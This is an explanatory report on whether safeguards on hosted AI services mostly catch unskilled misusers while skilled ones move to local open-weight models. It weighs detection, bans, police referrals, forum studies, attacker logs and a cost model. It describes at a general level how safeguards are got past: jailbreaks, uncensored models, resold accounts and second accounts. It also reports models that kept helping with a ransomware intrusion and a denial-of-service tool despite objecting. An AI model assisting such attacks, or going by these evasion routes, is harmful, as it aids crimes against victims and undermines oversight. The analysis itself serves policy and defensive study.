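# Who gets caught when safeguards run only on hosted AI services

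## How hosted services catch misuse and why local models escape it

Most people who use AI reach it through a hosted service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The model runs on the company's servers and answers through an app, a website or a programming interface. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can log it, refuse it and close the account that sent it. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, have published the trained parameters, or weights, of some of their models for anyone to download. Someone who runs one of these open-weight models on hardware they own or control has a local model, and no provider watches what they do with it.

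Companies can therefore police misuse such as fraud, hacking or planned violence only on their own services. One worry is that they then mostly catch people who lack the skill or money to run a capable model themselves, while better-equipped offenders go undetected. The opposing view is that much misuse still happens on hosted services, and that making it slower and riskier there stops a good deal of it. Both views depend on how detection works in practice.

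### One request through a hosted service

Someone who wants a hosted chatbot's help planning an attack on a former colleague usually needs an account, which ties the conversation to an email address and, on a paid plan, to a payment method. Anthropic also planned to check some users' identities by asking for a government ID or a photo, according to ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026).

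The next safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. They describe the usual response, "defence-in-depth", as layering imperfect safeguards so that a later one may stop what an earlier one let through.

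So other software examines the conversation too. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort content into acceptable and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Some of this monitoring covers long stretches of use, because a message that seems harmless alone can look suspect after twenty others. Anthropic also runs safeguards that block certain outputs in real time. Its *Usage Policy* states that triggering such a block is not in itself a violation, and that people in some fields, such as security research, can apply for looser settings.

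When the software flags an account, a person reviews it. OpenAI's reviewers look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or send the case up for closer investigation. A user whose messages never trip a classifier may still be noticed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from outside intelligence partners and public sources as well as from their own detection tools, and they try to identify who is behind an account where the evidence allows.

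When Anthropic finds misuse, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or remove them. OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. It also hears appeals, and in a small share of cases it goes to the police. Anthropic sometimes shares its findings with governments and other companies' threat researchers. It also uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers, which can make other people who misuse the service easier to catch.

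### The same request on a local model

If the person instead downloads an open-weight model and types the same words at home, nobody has a record of the request, though the site that distributed the file may have one of the download.

The model may well refuse, because its developer trained it to and the weights include that training. Refusal is the only step of the hosted process that can still work after a download. But the user can switch to an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. Such models are easy to find. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models modified to disable their safeguards or to perform harmful tasks, and they judge the technical defenses against such modification to be immature.

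When a model runs locally, every safeguard beyond the model's own refusal is lost. The provider's classifiers run on the provider's servers, so they cannot check the text. Reviewers have no log to read and no account to close, and the developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A local user can also keep rewording a refused request without any provider recording the attempts. On a hosted service, nine rewordings give a classifier nine more chances to detect the misuse, and Anthropic's policy treats deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards as a violation in their own right.

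When someone plans a crime with a local model, police can still follow a tip from a relative, seize a computer, trace a purchase or arrest the person after they act. But police lose one source of early warning, which matters most when the person would have told only a chatbot what they intended.

### Routes in between

Many people use open-weight models only through third-party hosts, which run the models for customers and charge for use. Unlike local use, this creates an account and a payment record. The host can also log and filter use and ban users, but it decides whether to do so. The model's developer normally sees nothing, and a user whom one host turns away can use the same model through another. A person can also rent a bare server and install a model on it. The cloud company then has a billing record, but the renter controls the model, so for monitoring purposes this is close to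 running it locally.

People can also reach hosted services indirectly. Anthropic forbids unauthorized resale of access to Claude, payment with stolen cards, and the use of someone else's account to get around a ban. Classifiers still check requests that arrive in these ways, but the account may be in the name of a reseller or a victim, who may then be banned instead of the person who made the request. Something similar can happen with legitimate business customers. If a firm builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic's rules bind the firm's end users, but Anthropic can most readily act against the firm's account.

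### Four meanings of "caught"

Being caught misusing AI can mean any of four things, though discussions of misuse often treat them as one. The provider may refuse a request but leave the user's account open. Software or a reviewer may flag the user, who may never learn of it. The provider may also ban the user's account, or report the user by passing their name or messages to the authorities, who may or may not prosecute.

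These measures can give different results, as they did in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the killings there. OpenAI's automated system detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff reviewed and banned it. They considered going to the police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Once the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the ban had not ended the person's use of ChatGPT. The same person had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting repeat offenders had missed. The safeguards had therefore caught this person eight months before the letter if we count flags or bans, but not if we count police reports.

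The published totals differ just as much. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, while the January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million for the previous six months. Anthropic includes bans for breaking its terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported regions, so neither figure is a count of dangerous people. In the first half of 2026, it also reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals.

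Reports to the authorities are far rarer. Over the same half-year Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse reports. About 84% of them came from hash-matching, which detects images already on file, so the total reflects uploads of known material more than attempts to generate new material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for those six months. Referrals over violence are much rarer still. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no earlier quarter for comparison and no count of resulting arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027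 but has not specified which numbers it will include.

What happens after a company reports a user to the police varies. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) retells two cases from press accounts. In August 2026, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the police. The man said he had been joking, and by early September officers had neither arrested nor charged him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, she faces a second-degree felony charge. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, information from OpenAI reached Brazil's Ministry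 of Justice through the FBI, and a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his side of the conversation without ChatGPT's replies.

### When companies go to the police

OpenAI's stated threshold for contacting police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company applies this flexibly, and a user does not have to have discussed a target, a means and a time for staff to judge the danger real. Mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. The threshold is lower than it was in June 2025, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first Tumbler Ridge account to the police if it found the account today.

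Anthropic is specific about children and vague about violence. It commits to reporting child sexual abuse material, activity that helps produce or spread it, and situations in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. For threats of violence it has published no threshold, as Brinsa points out. What it has is a permission. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the clause, in effect since July 8, 2026. Anthropic may share personal data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes:

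- complying with the law or an enforceable government request
- preventing serious harm to a person or property
- dealing with fraud or other illegal activity
- enforcing its terms and protecting rights, property and safety

That is much broader than OpenAI's wording, but it lists only what Anthropic may do, so a user cannot tell from it when the company will actually contact anyone. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that the July changes cover only the consumer plans. Business customers and developers have separate agreements.

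Companies initiate these referrals, but police can also request user data themselves, usually when they already have a suspect, and a different rule then applies. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it will release user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other account data, and 28 emergency requests.

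### Skill, money and caution

Skill and money both help misusers avoid hosted services, and a person can have one without the other, so sorting misusers into sophisticated and unsophisticated is a poor guide to who gets caught. Skill here means knowing how to choose and run a local model, how to tell when its answer is wrong, and what a provider can see. Money buys hardware, rented computing time or somebody else's help. A computer science student with an old laptop has the skill but can run only a small, weak model. A fraud gang with cash and no technical members can hire someone or pay for a ready-made service. A trained chemist may be dangerous in a laboratory but unable to set up the software. If skill is the main barrier to running local models, misusers will leave hosted services fairly quickly as the software gets easier to use. If money is the main barrier, the price of running a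 good model will matter more.

Skill also helps people who stay on hosted services. Someone good at getting around a hosted model's refusals has less reason to switch to a local one. They can keep using a stronger model than they could run at home, though the service may flag them.

Caution also affects who gets caught, separately from skill and money. The man in San Francisco and the woman in Florida both typed explicit threats into accounts that Anthropic could trace to them. He said he was joking, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Perhaps neither could have set up a local model, but it seems at least as likely that neither thought there was anything to hide from. Cases like these reach the newspapers because the messages were so explicit, so they are poor evidence about more careful people.

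Three questions remain open. The first is who gets caught, in each of the four senses, and whether those people really are less skilled or poorer than the misusers who go unseen. The second is how many blocked users carry on through a local model, a third-party host or a new account, and how many give up. The third, which depends on the other two, is what the published figures mean. A fall in bans could reflect less misuse, worse detection, or the same people working where no company can count them.

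## The case that enforcement falls on the unskilled and the poor

The view that hosted services mostly catch people who cannot leave them has two parts: a prediction that skilled and well-funded misusers will move out of sight, and a complaint that it is unfair to punish only the people left behind. Many writers make the prediction or something close to it, but far fewer make the complaint.

### What security researchers expect

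Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organization's data and demand money for it. *LLMs & Ransomware*, by SentinelLABS at the security company SentinelOne, predicts that "local and self-hosted models will be the default for higher-end crews". As those crews switch, the paper expects defenders to lose the view of their activity that AI companies now have. It also argues that AI is making it easier for low- and mid-skill criminals to enter the business, often with hosted models. If both trends continue, hosted services will have a growing number of beginners and few experts among their criminal users.

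SentinelLABS calls the shift likely rather than certain, and expects it only once criminals have improved their local tools. PromptLock, an early example of such a tool, was still clunky. SentinelLABS expects the trends it lists to develop over 12 to 24 months, and the latest events it discusses date from December 2025, so the forecast period ends around the end of 2027.

It also warns that outsiders know very little about how criminals use AI. Most of the information comes from AI companies' investigators, and a little comes from victims who find traces of a model after an attack. Since those investigators cannot see local use, a large shift to local models could happen without showing up in their reports, which also makes the forecast hard to confirm.

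The cases that came to light in 2026 provide mixed evidence. One involves The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), its administrator admitted in May that an internal database had leaked. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* quotes an analysis that partly credits the group's growth to "a few open-weight models with the safety filters removed". The group, which had a small team, had claimed 483 victims in 66 countries in under a year. This seems to fit the forecast, but open-weight models can also run on somebody else's servers. *GOLD SHERWOOD*, the security company Sophos's profile of the group, says only that the leaked chats show possible use of AI, particularly DeepSeek, and that exactly how the criminals used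 it is unclear. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a hosted chatbot.

A second gang stayed on hosted services. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware, based on files Sophos recovered in late August. The attackers gave AI agents stolen logins and a list of targets, and the agents mapped victims' networks and searched for passwords with little supervision. Three of the organizations whose networks the agents took over later appeared on the gang's leak site. The gang began almost exclusively with Anthropic's models, which are available only as a hosted service. It later added models from xAI and Moonshot and one from the coding assistant Cursor, perhaps because it was moving from building tools to carrying out break-ins.

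These criminals were skilled enough to break into networks themselves, and they used AI to test whether their tools could evade security software. Yet eight months after the last events in the SentinelLABS forecast, they were still using models that a provider could monitor. One gang is not enough to refute a forecast about cybercriminals in general, especially since a gang that used only local models would have been harder to find. But this gang's choice suggests that skilled people may stay on hosted services when they can get past the models' refusals.

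### Who is held back by restrictions

The closest academic version of this argument is *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which asks when a developer should publish a model's weights rather than keep the model behind a hosted service. It starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, but most casual offenders can't do any of these things.

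Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute for the withheld model, so the chance that someone still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline example, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year, and about 15% of them would still lack a substitute after two years. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain security software, have a rate of 0.70, and about 25% would still lack one. Commey suggests a rate near zero for opportunistic offenders, so nearly all of them would be held back for as long as the model is withheld.

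These rates are illustrative assumptions, so we can't use them to estimate how many criminals have found substitutes. But they show how a restriction that applies equally to everyone can mainly constrain the people with the fewest resources, including some defenders who have done nothing wrong.

### A model of the choice

Commey's model treats access as a matter of time. To see who would leave a hosted service that is already available, suppose that each misuser compares what the two routes are worth to them, in any unit, such as dollars of criminal profit:

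- V_H is the value of a hosted model that answers every request, and V_L is the value of the local model.
- r is the share of requests that the hosted service refuses.
- d is the detection rate, the fraction of misusers on the hosted service whom the provider identifies.
- S is what a misuser loses if the provider identifies them.
- C is the cost of running a model locally in money, time and effort, which is lower for people who are skilled or rich.

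A misuser goes local if:

V_L − C > V_H(1 − r) − dS

Suppose V_H is 100, the service refuses a fifth of requests (r = 0.2), the detection rate is 0.3 and a misuser who is caught loses 50. Refusals reduce the value of hosted use to 80, and the risk of detection reduces it by another 15, to 65.

If the local model's value, V_L, is 60, nobody leaves the hosted service, because even someone who could run the local model for free would do better by staying. With 100 skilled and 100 unskilled misusers, the provider would identify about 30 of each. If local models then improve until V_L is 85, a skilled user whose cost of running one is 10 would get 75 by going local and leaves, while an unskilled user whose cost is 40 would get only 45 and stays. The provider still identifies about 30 unskilled misusers but no skilled ones, even though its rules and detection have not changed.

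Skilled and unskilled people therefore sort differently only once local models are good enough. In this example, a skilled person leaves when V_L exceeds 75. An unskilled person would leave only if it exceeded 105, which is more than a hosted model that never refused would be worth. But if the software became easier to use and the unskilled person's cost fell below 20, they too would leave for a local model worth 85. The inequality could then be temporary, ending once both groups had left and the provider had nobody to catch.

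Running a model without safeguards does seem to be getting easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but they can download an uncensored model instead. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on defending models against such changes, cites an audit that found more than 8,600 altered models in public collections. More than half came in a format meant for ordinary home computers, and people had downloaded them tens of millions of times.

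Free access to other people's computers weakens the claim that only the rich can escape monitoring. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* scanned the internet for 293 days for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using local models, and found 175,108 that outsiders could reach, in 130 countries. About 5,000 of them were both capable and online most of the time. A criminal can use such a machine for free while its owner pays for the electricity. But the most common models on the exposed machines had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models, and most were compressed to fit modest hardware. In the example, C may be close to zero for someone who knows how to use these machines, but if V_L is only 60, they still have no reason to leave.

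The quality of the best local models matters more for ambitious misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading hosted models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI set. One of the hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. For someone refused that consistently, r would be close to 1 and the hosted model nearly worthless.

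### What stricter enforcement does in the model

Suppose the provider doubles its detection rate to 0.6. Hosted use is then worth 50, and a skilled person leaves once the local model is worth more than 60, instead of 75. Doubling the penalty instead would have the same effect on this choice, because only the product of detection rate and penalty, dS, matters. Either way, the people with the best alternative leave first, and the extra enforcement falls on those who remain.

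More refusals can drive out unskilled people as well. If the service refuses half of all requests, with the original detection rate and penalty, hosted use is worth 35. An unskilled person who could get 45 from a local model worth 85 then has a reason to leave, and the provider loses its chance to identify them.

Misusers can also stop, which we count as worth zero. If the local model is worth only 30 and the loss from detection is 300, hosted use is worth −10. Going local would also be worth −10 to the unskilled person, so they stop. It would be worth 20 to the skilled person, so they switch to the local model and continue undetected.

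These examples all assume that skilled and unskilled people face the same refusals and the same risk on a hosted service, which is probably wrong. Suppose a skilled person meets refusals only 5% of the time and has a 10% chance of detection. Hosted use is then worth 90 to them, so they stay even when going local would bring 75. This describes the Aur0ra gang better than the original example does. The provider would then identify 30% of unskilled misusers and 10% of skilled ones, so enforcement can fall mainly on the unskilled even if nobody leaves.

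The loss from detection also differs between people. A gang with spare accounts might lose only 5 from a ban instead of 50. Hosted use would then be worth 78.5 at the original refusal and detection rates, so the gang would stay. A careless person may not think about detection and so act as if d were zero. Hosted use then looks worth 80 to them, which is enough to keep even a skilled person from leaving.

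### Whether unequal enforcement is unfair

Few writers seem to argue outright that it is unfair to police hosted users but not local ones. The closest complaints are about other inequalities. An article in the Milwaukee Independent objects to a "two-tiered ecosystem" in which companies over-police ordinary users while governments and corporations use the same models for surveillance without scrutiny. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns of a different two-tier system, in which regulators examine closed models rigorously but let equally capable open-weight models through with little oversight. That would be unequal treatment of models and their developers, not of users. Commey does compare groups of users, but worries about defenders who lack access to good models, not about offenders who get banned. The fairness argument for misusers therefore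 has to draw on more general ideas about punishment.

The obvious reply is that everyone caught may be guilty. A fraudster whom Anthropic bans has no right to keep the account because another fraudster runs a model at home. Police never catch every burglar, and most people would call that enforcement incomplete rather than unfair. It becomes unfair if the police could catch rich burglars as easily as poor ones and choose to leave them alone. An AI company has made no such choice about people who run models at home, because it cannot see them.

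This defense is weaker for a company that both runs a hosted service and publishes weights. Commey describes OpenAI's 2025 release of its gpt-oss models, the smaller of which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI can ban someone from ChatGPT for a request that the person could make privately to a model OpenAI supplied. Before the release, OpenAI did test what the models could do after being deliberately retrained for harm. The company has a good reason to treat the published and hosted models differently if the published one is much less dangerous, but treating them differently is harder to justify if both are about equally useful for the crime in question.

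Some of those caught are also innocent. Anthropic reversed only about one in nine of the bans that people appealed, but those reversals show that mistakes are common enough to matter. Someone who can run a capable model at home avoids both this risk and a provider's monitoring of their conversations. This seems a better fairness complaint than the one on behalf of misusers, because it concerns people who have done nothing wrong. Companies can address part of it with careful human review and quick appeals, but anyone who cannot afford an alternative still loses privacy.

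Another reply is that unskilled people may be the right ones to watch, because AI helps them most. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* compares them with "script kiddies", hackers who understood little about computers but could use tools that others had written. Those tools let far more people carry out attacks, and AI is now increasing their number again. A chatbot's refusal might stop a beginner but not an expert. On this view, safeguards prevent the most additional harm when they bear mainly on beginners.

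But the largest improvement in ability need not cause the largest increase in harm. According to the same essay, AI systems do better in the hands of skilled attackers. In Commey's example, an adversary has an 86% chance of finding a substitute for a model within a year and a defender only 39%, yet publishing the model still adds more to the adversary's expected capability, because the adversary can do five times as much with it. Similarly, a gang that gets a modest boost from AI could do more damage than a beginner who gets a large one.

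Even so, a safeguard that stops only casual offenders can be worth having if they do a lot of the damage. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Releasing the model with safeguards then scores −1.112 for social welfare, compared with −1.955 for releasing it with minimal restrictions. Keeping it behind a hosted service scores −1.459, and giving it to selected defenders before a public release scores best, at −1.067. The ranking changes with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of them, hosted access ranked first in 18% of cases overall, but in 38% of those in the quarter with the most opportunistic misuse.

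The hardest objection to answer concerns the size of penalties. When offenders are difficult to catch, the standard economic model of law enforcement recommends, roughly, punishing the few who are caught more severely to deter others, since severe penalties are cheaper than more police. Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Fairness of Sanctions*, add the assumption that people care whether a penalty is fair, and find that the best penalty is then generally not extreme. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1993), in *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, find without appealing to fairness that the best penalty may be below the maximum if some people are harder to catch than others and the authorities cannot tell who they are before investigating.

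In AI misuse cases, this is a reason not to make an example of the people whom hosted services catch. They may be the least careful offenders rather than the worst, so their penalties should depend on what they did, not on how many others got away. A ban is usually mild enough for attempted fraud. A report to the police can have much heavier consequences, as it did for the farmer in Brazil, although courts rather than AI companies decide any sentence.

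*Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment*, a paper on regulation, shows how the same penalty can deter some people too much and others too little. A ban may take away a tool that one person needs for their job, while a gang may lose only the few minutes it takes to switch to a spare account. The paper finds that raising the chance of detection can work better than imposing large fines, and that it can help to combine measures that affect different people. Better detection on hosted services is of limited use against local models, because it gives skilled misusers another reason to switch to them. Combining measures is more promising, but one of them would have to reach people whom no provider is watching.

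## The case that hosted safeguards still hold misuse down

Defenders of hosted safeguards mostly accept that a skilled and determined offender can get around them, but argue that they hold down misuse by everyone else. Many would-be misusers have little to gain from AI, so modest obstacles are enough to put them off. Those who persist usually prefer the best hosted models to anything they could run themselves, so they stay where a provider can catch them.

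### How a small obstacle can matter

The first argument is that safeguards add friction, meaning that misuse takes more time, money and effort but is still possible. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week on a small online scam and makes $200, or $20 an hour. The scam depends on a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If the jailbreak stops working every week and finding another takes five hours, they earn about $13 an hour, and an ordinary job may pay better. The same five hours would not deter a gang hoping for a $500,000 ransom.

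How long a jailbreak lasts matters as much as how hard it is to find. If one lasted a year, the five hours spent finding it would average about six minutes a week, and the small scammer would hardly notice. So the friction argument depends on whether providers close workarounds quickly enough that people have to keep finding new ones, and whether those people run businesses with thin margins.

### The forum study

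The most detailed evidence on both points comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which studies what members of cybercrime forums tell each other about AI. It uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB database. The database holds more than 100 million posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, and includes forums on the dark web, which is reachable only through anonymity networks such as Tor.

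The researchers searched for the names of AI products and for general terms such as "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. That figure overstates how much criminals discuss AI, because a single matching word brought in a whole thread. The researchers had a local model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, sort the threads, and it put 97% of them in a category for threads with no clear connection to AI-assisted coding or hacking.

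Two of the researchers then closely analyzed 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, another 300 drawn from across the range of topics, and the 2,603 that the model had picked out. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. Without the random samples, AI-assisted coding would have looked far more common on the forums than it was. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

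They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, raising the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 more threads. The total grew by about 77,000 in seven months, after growing by 98,000 in the previous three years. Talk of AI was probably growing fast, though fuller data collection could explain part of the rise.

Until early 2024, forum members showed a lot of interest in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and often as retrained for crime. Members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and few described using the chatbots for anything useful. People who said they had built one much-publicized product withdrew it and admitted that it could do nothing that a jailbroken ChatGPT couldn't.

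Interest then moved to jailbreaking the mainstream models. This was easy at first, but from late 2024 members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many thought DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American rivals. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models that they could run offline, which keep working because nobody updates the model. But those models were generally much weaker and slower, and running them took a lot of computing power.

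Novices gained little from chatbots. They could ask for malicious code, but when it failed they didn't know enough to find the fault or describe it to the chatbot. They could also get scripts that others had already written and tested, often for free. Experienced members mocked some of the attempts novices posted. People who could already program saved time, mainly on routine work such as looking up error messages, but then spent some of it checking the AI's code. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new vulnerability.

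Much of this changed in degree after January 2026, when forum members began using Claude widely to write software, as company programmers were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Members still wanted jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that companies were closing the simpler ones. In a common kind of post, a member announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money.

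### Why critics of the industry credit safeguards

Hughes and colleagues find guardrails "both useful and effective" at adding friction for novices, and acknowledge that this may seem odd in a critical paper. They repeat the charge that developers deliberately ignored known risks of generative AI, and they want serious regulation of the large platforms' business models. They also distrust security companies' reports, because those companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

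They reach this conclusion by treating cybercrime as a collection of small technology businesses. Most copy methods that already work, earn little from each victim and make money only at a large scale. An owner can't build an automated operation on a jailbreak that may fail next week. Collier and Thomas had earlier helped study police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The authors argue that this kind of enforcement makes the business more costly and harder to expand, even though new sellers keep replacing the old ones. They think AI safeguards work in a similar way.

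Their other evidence is that in 2023, a forum member offered to make fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Few people would pay for such images if anyone could make them with a mainstream tool, so the existence of a market suggests that safeguards were keeping some buyers from making their own. The authors propose tracking these prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. But prices could also fall because more sellers had entered the market.

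All of this is better evidence that safeguards hinder misuse than that they prevent harm. The University of Edinburgh announced that guardrails were "having significant effects in reducing harm", but the researchers studied forum posts and did not measure how many crimes people committed. Some of their findings also point to a different explanation. Novices got little out of dark AI, even though its sellers advertised it as having no safeguards. If a novice can't use a model's answer, it makes little difference whether the model refuses.

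Safeguards probably most affect people who know enough to use what a model gives them but not enough to manage without it or to keep getting past its refusals. The study doesn't estimate how many such people there are.

Safeguards are also limited because a lot of criminal work doesn't look criminal. At a conference in London, Collier said that most of the coding in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small startup needs. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* quotes him as saying that many forum members therefore "don't actually need to jailbreak Claude to get real utility out of it". Refusals don't hinder requests that look innocent, so a fraudster who asks for a customer database gets the same help as a shopkeeper. The provider may still ban the fraudster on other evidence.

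### Why many criminals stay with hosted models

The second argument is that offenders want the best tools, and hosted services have them. In July 2026, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which required significant expertise and computing power. He was the only analyst to make this point in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, which is mainly about how barriers to cybercrime were falling, partly because open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading hosted ones.

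The same article describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker had AI agents do most of the work. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that uncovered it, thought someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Walton was less impressed. The AI may have made up the payment address, and the attacker hadn't encrypted the data in a recoverable way, so the victim had little reason to pay.

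Other evidence supports Walton on hackers' preferences. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum members of all skill levels looking into local models to avoid bans and keep their work private. Few got good results. A seller of hacking tools, who presumably had the skill and a business reason to succeed, called local models "more of a burden than something productive". In July, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) still ranked commercial models as the most common route to misuse, whether people paid for access or stole it. Both reports come from the same company, so they are not independent of each other.

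Check Point's researchers also cite test results from RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. Hosted models reliably wrote exploit code that at least compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while the code from local models was often broken. One of the hosted models was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the test is a poor guide to the gap between hosted and local models in late 2026.

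Even people who can't afford a subscription often look for a hosted model. Sophos found forum sellers offering cheap access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts and resold keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. Some buyers use someone else's access because they want a better model than they could run locally, which weakens the idea that lack of money keeps people on hosted services.

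Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for campaigns that lasted weeks. As with the Aur0ra gang, this preference for a hosted service suggests that refusals often fail to stop these criminals, which is awkward for defenders of safeguards.

Stricter safeguards can still make a hosted model less attractive to criminals, as the sorting model above predicts. According to ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*, the security company Forescout found that forum users favored Claude, while newer ChatGPT models were losing popularity because of their stronger guardrails. OpenAI's safeguards seem to have reduced criminal interest in its models, but some of that interest may have moved to a competitor.

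### What attackers' own logs show

The most direct evidence against the friction argument is an analysis published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat-research group at the network company Cisco. Talos studied prompt logs and project files that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Most of the hackers had used hosted models, and Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Most of the hackers got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, and one who was refused switched to an uncensored model.

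Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but understood why it was difficult (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Security professionals find vulnerabilities and carry out test break-ins for a living, he said, so the models have to support people whose requests look much like a criminal's.

These logs cover different people from the forum study, which may be why they are hard to reconcile with forum members' complaints that jailbreaks were scarce. Talos could study only hackers who had used AI enough to leave files behind and were careless enough to expose them. Anyone who gave up after a few refusals, or never tried, is likely to be missing. Forums are likely to underrepresent people whose methods work, since they have less reason to ask for help. Talos therefore probably understates how many people safeguards deter, and the forum study may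 overstate it.

In one of the Talos cases, safeguards slowed an operator but did not stop them from getting an attack tool. The operator, who had little understanding of programming, used a model to build a tool for denial-of-service attacks and claimed it was for testing. As the purpose became clearer, the model repeatedly objected, and the operator had to keep arguing to get each repair or improvement. By then the model had already supplied the basic tool, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send traffic to a target.

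Talos agrees with Hughes and colleagues that skilled people gain far more from AI than novices do. But two other cases suggest that AI can be very useful to people who are skilled at one part of a crime and weak at another. In one, a French-speaking hacker used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a critical software flaw, into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Talos rated the hacker a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator. The hacker scanned 9,180 internet-connected machines and took credentials and source code from 54 systems.

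The other case involved someone who knew the bulk-email business well but was less skilled at programming. AI built and ran most of a platform designed to handle tens of millions of addresses. The platform broke down constantly, and much of the AI's work was fixing problems it had caused. Still, Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do. Such people don't fit neatly into either of the groups that forum members describe, and the loss from weak safeguards may be greatest with them.

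### Whom the forums leave out

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and private chats. Check Point Research notes that the most capable criminals leave far fewer traces on open forums. Its example is VoidLink, sophisticated malware built by a single developer who used a commercial AI coding tool to produce more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Experts first attributed it to a team working for months, and investigators learned of the AI's role only because the developer left internal files exposed.

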